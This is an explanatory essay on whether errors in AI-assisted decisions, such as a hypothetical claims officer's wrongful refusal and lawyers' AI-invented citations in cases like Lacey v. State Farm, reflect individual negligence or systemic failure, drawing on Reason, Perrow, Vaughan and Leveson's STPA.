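# Systemic failure and individual negligence in decisions made by people and AI systems together

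## What changes when people and AI systems decide together

Organisations now make many decisions about people and money in two steps. An AI system proposes a decision, and a person approves or rejects it. When a harmful error gets through, the usual explanation is that the person was careless. Another explanation, from research on accidents and on how organisations divide up work, is that the arrangement has changed what an ordinary careful person can notice, check and answer for. The two explanations differ on where the fault lies and what needs fixing, and they are easier to compare on a single case.

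### A claims officer, before and after

Suppose an insurer employs a claims officer who decides 40 disability claims a day. The insurer then installs an AI system that reads each file, summarises it and drafts a decision, and the officer now approves or rejects 400 drafts a day. One draft refuses a woman's income payments on the ground that no specialist has confirmed her diagnosis. A specialist has confirmed it, in a letter on page 31 of a scanned attachment, but the summary omits the letter. The officer approves the refusal. The woman lives on borrowed money for four months until she wins an appeal.

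The officer is the operator (the person using or supervising the AI system), the insurer is the deployer (the organisation that puts it to work), and the company that built it is the developer. The officer's job title is the same as before, but most of the job is different:

| | 40 files a day | 400 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read the evidence and reach a decision | Check a decision that already exists |
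| Time per file, in an eight-hour day | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Errors to find | Doubtful points in many files | Perhaps four wrong drafts in 400, all of them well written |
| Evidence shown | The whole file | A summary and a draft, with the file behind a link |
| Power to stop the process | The officer can hold a file and ring the claimant | The officer can reject one draft; only a manager can pause the system |
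| Who signs | The officer | The officer |

These conditions make up the officer's decision environment. A change in them is a structural shift if it makes any competent person in the role more or less likely to err. The table shows that the officer still signs the decisions, but nearly all the conditions they work under have changed. It doesn't show how large the shift was. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty for a simple claim, and the new process may well produce fewer wrong decisions per hundred files than the officer did unaided.

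Someone who checks a finished draft can skip, without noticing, the search for evidence that they would have to make if they were deciding the file themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI and then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that set off no alarm, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They either ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or saw evidence of it and misread it. The woman's refusal is also a silent defect, since the draft reads well and follows from the summary. But disability claims differ from code, and an officer has a duty to the claimant that a participant in an experiment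 lacks, so the study is better evidence that this kind of lapse happens than of how often it would happen in a claims office.

The interviews contain some evidence for both explanations. One person said they examined the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew when their checking had lapsed and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness.

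The missing letter is a different problem, because even an attentive reader of the summary would not have seen it. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) calls the loss of caveats and assumptions as an analysis passes from hand to hand "qualification attrition". For example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, yet the executive commits the organisation on grounds that no longer support the decision. Hill separates authority, which is permission to commit, from accountability, which is the obligation to explain oneself to people who can question the decision. The claims officer has both on paper but now has to go looking for the grounds for the decision. Hill's account is a theory about executives and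 includes no measurements. Hill also points out that a long chain can preserve the important caveats while a short one hides them, so the length of the chain matters less than whether the caveats survive.

### Two names for poor checking

The officer may have shown what psychologists call automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, reproduces the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues in place of their own search for information. Following wrong advice, as the officer did, is a "commission error". Missing an unflagged problem, for example by paying a fraudulent claim because the system raised no warning, is an "omission error".

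Researchers first described the bias in aviation and similar work, long before current AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, the bias persists with current tools, including in medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

Complacency means checking a usually reliable machine less than its remaining errors warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, lists three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some norm requires, and a failure results. Both experts and novices become complacent, and complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the machine failed more often, though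 they still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

The norm in this definition is a problem because officers may not have time to meet it. If the insurer's target allows 72 seconds a file, and opening every attachment takes five minutes, then an officer who meets the target checks less than the errors warrant, and so does everyone else in the office. The definition would count them all as complacent, even though the schedule explains the missed checks at least as well as complacency does.

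### The person approach and the system approach

The psychologist James Reason gave the two rival explanations their standard names. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote about medicine, but the distinction carries over easily to decisions people make with AI systems. The person approach traces an unsafe act to something in the individual, such as forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, so its remedies are retraining, discipline or another written procedure. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organisations. It treats errors as consequences of working conditions, and focuses on improving those conditions and on building barriers that catch errors before they do harm. An insurer taking the person approach would warn the officer and remind staff to open attachments. One taking the system approach would investigate why the summaries omit scanned letters and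 why no later step caught the omission. Reason would call the gap in the summaries a latent condition, meaning a weakness that stays harmless until something triggers it.

Reason's main argument for the system approach is that mishaps recur in patterns. The same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so removing one person leaves the next exposed to the same circumstances. Reason also cites a figure from aviation maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. The figure comes from one industry in the 1990s and depends on how the assessors defined blameless. Reason adds that blaming individuals suits managers because it separates the act from the institution. This may well be true, but a manager with a bad motive can still be right about a particular employee.

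The system approach is related to the older socio-technical theory, which began in British coal mining. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had worked. Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that Bamforth found men on a new seam working in groups that managed themselves and swapped tasks and shifts, with few accidents and high output. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work so that each man did a single task and supervisors handled coordination. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper described the effects of this split. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the paper, a few men in the older hand-working teams did the whole job together, but no shift on the longwall could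 see all of it, and infighting and blaming followed. Trist concluded that researchers should study the whole work system, people and equipment together, because performance depended on how well the two fitted each other. The equivalent term for decisions is "joint system", meaning the people, machines, procedures and organisation that together produce a decision. In the insurer's case, the joint system includes the officer, the drafting system and the daily target.

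*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two longwall faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid separately and responsible for one main task. On the other, 41 men shared one pay note and rotated through the tasks. The men in separate groups tended to be careless about whatever came after their own task. Fillers, whose pay depended on tons shovelled, gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the pullers on the next shift. Men on that face spent a quarter of all working time on extra work that one group had made for another. They lost 6.8% of possible shifts to accidents, against 3.2% on the other face, and 20.0% to absence of all kinds, against 8.2%.

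The researchers concede that they compared only one face of each kind. The men on the shared face had also chosen their own team, and they differed from the others in pay and in the variety of their work, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which of these made the difference. The study is still useful here because the fillers really were careless in setting supports, and they worked under an arrangement that paid them for tonnage and left the consequences to another shift. The claims officer is in a similar position, clearing a queue and never seeing the appeals. Managers had commended the divided face as a normal operation, and when they first saw the results they did not believe that the organisation of the team could be the cause.

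*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields, and argues that many failures come from connected social and technical conditions more than from isolated technical faults. In one of its examples, employers reduce people to "button-clicking" monitors for short-term efficiency, and those people gradually lose their grasp of what is going on. The paper's synthesis of other people's findings shows that the complaint is widespread, but it does not estimate the share of failures that such conditions explain.

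### Would anyone else have caught it?

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, so a wrong decision is not necessarily negligent. English judges have often excused a wrong decision as a mere "error of judgment", but as Gregson notes in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, the House of Lords objected that the phrase "tells us nothing", since such an error may or may not be negligent. The decision still has to be compared with what a reasonable person would have done, and the difficulty is in defining "the same position". A reasonable person with 12 minutes and the whole file would probably find page 31, but it is much less clear that someone with 72 seconds and a summary would.

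Investigators can make this comparison with the substitution test, which Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain, proposed in 1995. *Consequences 7*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes the test. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same work area who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the newcomer would probably have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is no, Johnston held, blaming the person only obscures the system's faults. In a variant, the investigator asks the person's colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same.

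The insurer could replace the thought experiment with a real test by putting the same file into the queues of 20 comparable claims officers on an ordinary day, without telling them. Asking them afterwards would give weaker evidence, because by then they know about the four months. If 17 of the 20 approve the refusal, the officer's error is what the job normally produces. If only two do, something about this officer or this occasion needs explaining.

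Even when peers would have acted differently, something other than carelessness may explain what a person did. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which health service managers use when an incident raises concerns about an individual's conduct, starts with the substitution test. If peers would have acted differently, managers check whether the person missed training that the others received and whether supervision was normal. They then check whether there was an agreed protocol, and whether it was workable and reflected accepted practice. Suppose the insurer requires officers to open every medical attachment before refusing a claim. Nobody can do that at 400 drafts a day, so breaking the rule is little evidence of carelessness. The later questions cover recklessness or intent, health, and mitigating circumstances. If managers suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice, the inquiry into the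 individual stays open even when peers would have done the same.

The test compares the officer with actual colleagues, whereas negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do. This weakness matters a good deal for AI-assisted work, where a whole office may fall into approving drafts unread, and everyone would then pass. A pass is therefore good evidence that the arrangement caused the failure, but weaker evidence that the officer took proper care.

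The two explanations can also both be true, and showing that the officer or the insurer was at fault does not reduce the fault of the other. If the officer approved the last 60 drafts on a Friday in four minutes, which no colleague would do, and the woman's refusal was among them, the officer was careless. The insurer may still have built a queue in which careful colleagues would often have missed the letter. It may also have been negligent if it set the target without testing whether anyone could check a draft in 72 seconds, or if it knew that the summaries skipped scanned pages.

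### Cause, blame and prevention

Much of the disagreement comes from answering one question with evidence about another. It helps to separate what caused the failure, who deserves blame for it, and what would prevent the next one. Three things caused the refusal: the summary omitted a letter, the target discouraged anyone from looking for it, and the officer clicked "approve". Blame depends on what each party knew and could have done, but the best fix may fall to someone who did nothing wrong. For example, the developer could block any refusal while a medical attachment remains unopened, whether or not the developer was at fault.

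Some institutions already use different procedures for systemic failure and individual negligence. Under NHS England's *A just culture guide*, safety investigations do not assign blame or manage individual staff, because doing so gets in the way of learning. A separate process deals with individuals, and staff are still accountable for gross negligence and deliberate acts.

The main positions combine their answers about cause, blame and prevention differently. Those who hold the individual at fault usually see the officer's approval as the decisive cause, or at least as the last chance to stop the harm, and they look to training and sanctions for prevention. Followers of Reason find the cause in the conditions and the barriers, rarely blame individuals, and redesign the work to prevent further harm. One can also consistently accept this system account of the cause and still blame the officer,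 on the ground that someone who knows the conditions are bad should slow down or refuse to sign. Others accept the same account but conclude that when enough people and a machine share a decision, it may not be fair to blame anyone.

Who deserves blame and how to prevent errors are separate questions, but their answers can affect each other. Someone who expects blame may check more carefully and may also hide mistakes. James Reason thought the hiding did serious damage, because an organisation that never hears about its near misses cannot find the conditions that repeatedly lead people into error. However, if automation bias varies with accountability, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests, making officers answer for their approvals could prevent some errors. We cannot determine the size of either effect by arguing about what the officer deserves.

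## The case for holding the individual at fault

Those who blame the person who approved an error start from a duty that the person accepted. A lawyer who files a brief in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law supports its arguments (*Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. 2025). The certification covers the whole brief, whether a person or an AI system drafted it. On this view, the claims officer who clicks "approve" makes much the same promise to the claimant, and a professional who cannot keep that promise should not sign.

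The lawyer has also had plenty of warning. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge wrote, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." In an earlier case, *United States v. Cohen*, a defence lawyer told the court that she had been unable to verify citations in a colleague's brief. Her example shows only that checking was possible, while the substitution test depends on what most lawyers would have done.

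The last part of the argument is deterrence. Penalizing one lawyer gives every other lawyer a reason to check, so blame can prevent errors even if the penalized lawyer has already learned the lesson.

### What a two-minute check is worth

Negligence law has a formula for deciding which precautions a reasonable person takes. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is at fault for skipping a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

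Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour can look up a citation in two minutes, so the burden of checking, B, is $10. Suppose also that one in 100 citations supplied by an AI tool is false, and that a false one costs the client, the opponent and the court $5,000 in total. Then the expected loss, P × L, is $50, which is more than B, so skipping the check is negligent. It stays negligent until fewer than one citation in 500 is false.

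These invented figures probably favor the lawyer. In *Lacey*, the special master, a private judge appointed by the court, spent $26,100 worth of time on the false citations. The loss can also go well beyond fees. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal for which ChatGPT invented police testimony. For P, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated (produced plausible but false material) at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates are for the tools' answers, not for citations in finished briefs, and tools have improved since. But they would have to improve a great deal more before a two-minute check stopped being worthwhile.

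If only one citation in 5,000 were false, the expected loss would be $1, and the formula would no longer require a $10 check. A duty to verify that rests on this formula therefore depends on the tool's reliability, while a duty that rests on the lawyer's signature depends less on it.

Citations are also about the easiest case for the formula, because anyone can check one quickly and the result is nearly decisive. Much AI oversight is different. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI system because it detects tumours from patterns no clinician can see. No amount of effort would let the clinician verify such a finding by eye, so B "effectively approaches infinity". Htin adds that when courts cannot tell what B was, they tend to reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have skipped a precaution.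 The two-minute figure also leaves out the effort of staying alert through hundreds of correct outputs to catch a rare wrong one, which people do badly.

The claims officer's case poses another difficulty, because the formula does show negligence but most of it seems to be the insurer's. Opening every attachment in a file takes five minutes, which costs $2.50 at the officer's wage of $30 an hour. If four drafts in 400 are wrong, opening the attachments would expose the error, and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $2,000, then P × L is $20 a file and the attachments are worth opening. The officer has time to do this for any one file, but doing it for all 400 would take more than 33 hours, and the officer works eight. The insurer could have them all checked by employing three or four more officers.

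The employer can raise B in other ways too. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) describes hypothetical adjusters with heavy caseloads whose managers grade them on efficiency. The adjusters must justify in writing each departure from the system's flag, so agreeing with it always takes less work. The article's principle is that "responsibility follows authority", although how courts divide fault between operators, employers and makers is a separate matter.

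### Invented citations in court

The individual view is strongest for court filings. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the count at 2,334 on November 23. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of these decisions involve people representing themselves. They often cannot afford a lawyer, and they never took on a professional's duties, so the argument from accepted duty applies mainly to the other decisions.

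Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the database in October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 US cases, 587 involved a lawyer. Of those, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment, a category that includes fines and awards of the other side's fees. Most of these lawyers therefore paid nothing. Among the payments, the median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204.

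The judges' reasons matter more than the size of the penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court asked about them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm for failing as gatekeepers and then defending the false citations, and found "acts of conscious avoidance". A person who avoids finding out has made a choice, and software design and deadlines don't fully explain it away.

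Later judges have reasoned in a similar way. Vaquill reports that in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction for a more forthcoming answer. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but did not correct his misdescription of the cases. He also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm, which had written rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. This looks like an example of a member failing even though the organisation had done its part.

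Judges make allowances for a lawyer's position. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the conduct rules over false AI citations. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

It is much less clear that the sanctions deter anyone. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023, the year of *Mata*, to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Lawyers' use of AI grew over the same years, so the rate of false citations per AI-assisted brief may have fallen while the count rose. Nobody knows the rate, because briefs with no errors, or with errors that went unnoticed, aren't counted. Worldwide, cases fell from 462 in the first quarter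 of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible, which would mean that they did more to reduce the number of cases than three years of well-publicised fines.

The errors are not confined to people who are obviously careless. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers on both sides of the same case. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew his own opinion in July 2025 after fabricated quotes turned up in it. These are only anecdotes, but they give some reason to doubt that a competent professional would have noticed the errors.

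### Two firms and one brief

*Lacey v. State Farm* shows how hard it can be to identify the individual at fault. In April 2025, two law firms representing the homeowner Jacqueline Lacey against her insurer, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

The lawyers' sworn statements, attached to the Central District of California's order, show how the error passed from one lawyer to the next. A senior lawyer at Ellis George was preparing for a trial that began on the day the brief was due. He used three AI research tools to prepare an outline and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. An associate there drafted the brief and checked only the cases he had found himself. He had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards, and believed its lawyers had already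 checked the outline's cases. A partner at K&L Gates read the draft for its argument and assumed the people filing it would check the citations. The senior lawyer, whose firm filed the brief, assumed someone had already checked them.

Each of these assumptions is understandable, but together they meant that nobody checked. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialist AI tools until they had completed training, but this precaution did not cover AI text emailed by a trusted colleague.

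The case is a good example for the system approach up to the point when the special master, retired magistrate judge Michael Wilner, tried to look up two of the authorities, failed, and wrote to the lawyers. They removed those two and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Their email called the errors inadvertent and did not mention AI. The lawyers now knew that at least two of the original 27 citations were bad, and checking the other 25 at two minutes each would have taken 50 minutes, so P had jumped while B had barely changed. When Wilner demanded an explanation, lawyers at both firms checked every citation within three days.

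Wilner thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part. He found the lawyers' collective conduct reckless and "tantamount to bad faith", and wrote that no reasonably competent attorney should hand research and writing to AI, particularly without verifying the result. He also called the affair "a collective debacle". He threw out the briefs, denied Lacey's side access to the documents it had sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 jointly. He sanctioned no individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies and did not think "piling on" would be just.

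Wilner agreed that exposure alone would stop these lawyers from doing it again, but he still imposed financial sanctions on their firms, partly to deter other lawyers. Lacey also lost the motion, even though Wilner described her as "clearly not at fault".

Systemic failure and individual negligence each explain part of this case. The first version went unchecked because of how two firms had divided the work, but the second came from people who had been told there was a problem and chose a quick fix. The lawyers did not use the system as an excuse. The senior lawyer wrote that their process "broke down at several levels across both firms", but also that he had read the State Bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to double-check his sources.

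### What the 94% figure measured

Officials and companies have often said that human error causes 94% of road crashes. This is the most famous statistic in favour of individual fault, and it comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), published by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The method behind the figure picked out one stage, whereas Wilner followed the error through every stage.

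Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA's researchers investigated a sample of 5,470 crashes at the scene. They normally gave each crash a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, which was often the last failure in the chain. They assigned this reason to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. If a driver took a badly signed bend too fast, the critical reason would be the driver's speed. The sign would not affect the 94% figure, although the survey had a separate category for factors that made a crash more likely. The researchers also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could have missed internal faults.

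The paper warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. Officials dropped that warning, and the transportation department and state agencies recast the finding as 94% of serious crashes happening "due to human error", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board that investigates US transport accidents, objected in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that the number was "almost letting everybody else off the hook". NHTSA had by then removed the figure from its materials, days after she criticised it in public. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still write in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that the agency attributes 94% of crashes to driver error.

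The figure has some value. Stanford CIS (2013) lists other studies with similar results, including a 2001 US study in which a driver's behavioural error "caused or contributed to" 99% of the crashes investigated. Drivers' actions seem to contribute to nearly every crash, and a different action would often have prevented it. But the percentages for contributing causes can add up to more than 100%. For example, driver error could contribute to 99% of crashes and poor road design to half of them. Homendy likewise held that individuals have a responsibility to make safe decisions, as do planners, engineers and regulators.

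The method would produce even more lopsided results for AI-assisted decisions. If an insurer requires a person to approve every AI draft, that person's approval is the last step before every wrongful refusal. A survey of critical reasons would attribute nearly 100% of these refusals to claims officers, and that share would hardly change if the drafts became ten times better or worse.

### Lapses and choices

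The breakdown behind the 94% also suggests the system theorists' first reply to the deterrence argument, which is that a threatened penalty works by changing what someone chooses to do. Among the crashes that NHTSA assigned to drivers, 41% involved recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction or failing to look properly. Another 33% involved decision errors, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap, and 7% involved sleep and similar failures. A driver who does not see a cyclist has not chosen to hit her. Drivers who fail to look are already risking their own lives, so a larger fine seems unlikely to make them look.

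James Reason's classification of errors supports the reply. Xiao and colleagues report that Reason sorted errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. Roughly, a slip is doing something other than what one intended, a lapse is forgetting a step, and a mistake is carrying out a bad plan as intended. None of the three involves choosing to do harm. An officer who reads a fluent summary and never suspects that a letter is missing is not weighing a penalty, so a heavier one would not change what the officer does at that moment.

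This is a good reply, but many lapses follow from an earlier choice. The inattentive driver may have picked up a phone. The senior lawyer in *Lacey* chose to send an AI-assisted outline without labelling it, though he did not choose to file false citations. A lawyer can also decide in advance to look up every citation in every brief, so that catching a fake doesn't depend on feeling suspicious. Deterrence could plausibly encourage that habit. Experiments can test whether being accountable makes people check AI output more carefully.

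The reply does not apply to what people do once they know of a problem, as in *Mata* and the second *Lacey* brief. Nor does it rebut the view that a careless person deserves blame even if blaming them deters nobody. And if penalties work best on deliberate choices, they should work on managers too, since an insurer can take weeks to decide whether to set a target of 400 drafts a day, while the officer has 72 seconds for each one.

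## The case that organisations produce the failure

The search for causes outside the person who made the mistake goes back at least to the Second World War, when crews kept crash-landing the American B-17 bomber. Alphonse Chapanis, an Army Air Force psychologist, found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and close together, so busy pilots sometimes retracted the gear when they meant to move the flaps. He put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear switch and a wedge on the flap switch. According to *State of science*, a review of research on human error by Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), these mistakes then virtually disappeared. The review also quotes a 1947 study in which practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported making errors with cockpit controls. Most of the pilots who crashed would therefore probably have passed the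 substitution test, because other pilots in their place could have made the same mistake.

This is some of the clearest evidence for the system approach, because the errors stopped while the pilots stayed the same. Few failures in an insurer's office or a hospital can be traced to a single part such as a switch. Later theorists looked for causes further from the operator, and they disagree about how far to look and whether good management can prevent the failures they describe.

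### Small faults that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He held that technologies are prone to accidents when they have two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as the condition in which a change in one part rapidly changes many others. In a system with both, small independent faults can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design,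 even if they are rare.

The insurer from the earlier example could build a system like this without noticing. Suppose its scanning contractor starts saving letters as images instead of text. The AI system that writes the summaries reads only text, so it leaves those letters out. A fraud filter then flags claims without medical evidence as suspicious and sends them to a fast queue for refusal. Each part works as its maker intended, but together they send claimants with specialist letters to that queue. The coupling is tight if the officer's approval stops the payments that night. It would be looser if payments continued for 14 days while the claimant could object. The woman in the example could then have pointed to page 31 before she had to borrow money.

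Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help much, because each one adds parts that can interact. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic. A wrongful refusal is far less harmful than a meltdown, so someone who agrees with Perrow could accept the claims system, but would expect some wrongful refusals however carefully the officers worked.

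### Layers with the same hole

Reason wrote that the latent conditions designers and managers create do harm in two ways. Some provoke errors in the workplace, as the target of 400 drafts a day does. Others leave a lasting gap in the defences, as the summaries do when they omit scanned letters. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely matters, because the next slice stops the error. An accident happens when the holes in every slice briefly line up. Reason also compared front-line staff's errors to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. Managers can deal with the errors one at a time, but it is better to remove the conditions that produce them.

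For AI systems, the picture is most useful for asking why the holes line up. Suppose an automatic consistency check, the claims officer and a later audit each miss one wrongful refusal in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same summary, every refusal that is wrong because of a letter missing from that summary gets past them, even though the insurer may count them as three layers of protection.

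NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had a rubber seal, called an O-ring, and a second one as a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the second seal failed because the first did. The people deciding on the launch had also believed, because there was a backup, that the shuttle would survive cold weather even if the first seal failed.

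### How an organisation gets used to a defect

Before the Challenger launch, some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors understood the danger from cold, and a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to act on those warnings to pressure at both NASA and the contractor. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 study of the launch introduced the term "normalization of deviance". It describes how people in an organisation notice a defect, see nothing terrible happen, and come to regard the defect as acceptable, so that each safe flight seems to justify the next.

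NASA had many shuttle defects to get used to. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the shuttle had over 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. By comparison, it had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category. The accident that destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 also followed a problem that engineers had known about for two decades, foam breaking off the fuel tank during launch.

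Much the same could happen at the insurer. Suppose a tester finds in March that the summaries omit 3% of scanned letters, and a manager approves a three-month exception because no claimant has complained. There are still no complaints in June, so the manager renews the exception. By the following spring, the staff manual gives 3% as the normal rate. The lack of complaints was poor evidence, because a claimant who is refused has no way of knowing that nobody read the letter.

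Vaughan's process requires a defect that people know about, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how work can become dangerous even when nobody has noticed one. In his 1997 model, which Read and colleagues summarise, managers push for efficiency, workers prefer to save effort, and everyone adapts within the limits they are given. Over time, the work moves toward the boundary of unacceptable performance.

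Claims officers might start with 200 drafts a day and open every attachment. They learn that most attachments repeat the summary, so they open them only for refusals. The manager sees they have spare time and raises the target to 300. The officers then open only the attachments with promising file names, which frees enough time for a target of 400. Nobody decided that officers should approve refusals without reading the evidence. Each step looked safe because the previous one had caused no visible trouble, and officers who join after the last step learn this as the normal way to do the job.

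Rasmussen's account gives the officers some part in what happened, because they took the shortcuts before the manager raised the target. It works better as an explanation of why careful people end up working carelessly than as an excuse for every shortcut.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from accidents that are hard to attribute to the failure of any part. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she said in remarks reported by the trade magazine Control. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which a person or a piece of software has to keep a process within safe limits. An accident happens when that controller acts on an inaccurate model of the process, acts too late, or lacks the power to act.

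Leveson and John Thomas turned this idea into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Next they draw the control loops, showing who can act on what and what information comes back. Then they look for unsafe control actions, which are actions that would create a hazard if taken, not taken or taken at the wrong time. Finally they ask how each unsafe action could happen and write requirements to prevent it.

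Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a model that estimates how likely each new patient is to deteriorate, based on age, symptoms, pulse, temperature and blood oxygen. The model suggests a priority, and a triage nurse confirms or changes it. A short analysis might produce this:

| Part of the analysis | Result for the triage model |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment starts too late |
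| Hazard | A patient who needs treatment within minutes is waiting in the low-priority queue |
| Control loop | The nurse sets the patient's priority. The model's score, the vital signs and the patient's appearance tell the nurse how ill the patient is |
| Unsafe control action | The nurse confirms low priority when the model has no oxygen reading for a seriously ill patient |
| How it could happen | The software fills the gap with a normal value and shows the same green label either way, so the nurse believes the score includes a real reading |
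| Design requirement | The software must show no score until it has an oxygen reading taken since the patient arrived, and must name the missing reading |

The unsafe control action is specific because it has five parts: the controller (the nurse), the action (setting low priority), the type of problem (the nurse takes the action when it is unsafe), the context (a missing reading for a seriously ill patient) and the resulting hazard. The analysts would then consider other types of problem, such as a nurse failing to raise the priority of a patient who gets worse in the waiting room.

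Nothing in this example failed, because the software filled gaps with normal values as the developer intended and the nurse followed the protocol. The most likely error is a mistaken belief the nurse holds about the score. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual sources of trouble with human operators: missing, late or unclear feedback; a wrong idea of how the system behaves; and faulty instructions. The triage example has the first two. The requirement is easy to test. The hospital can run 500 old records through the software with the oxygen readings removed, and if even one produces a score, the software fails the test.

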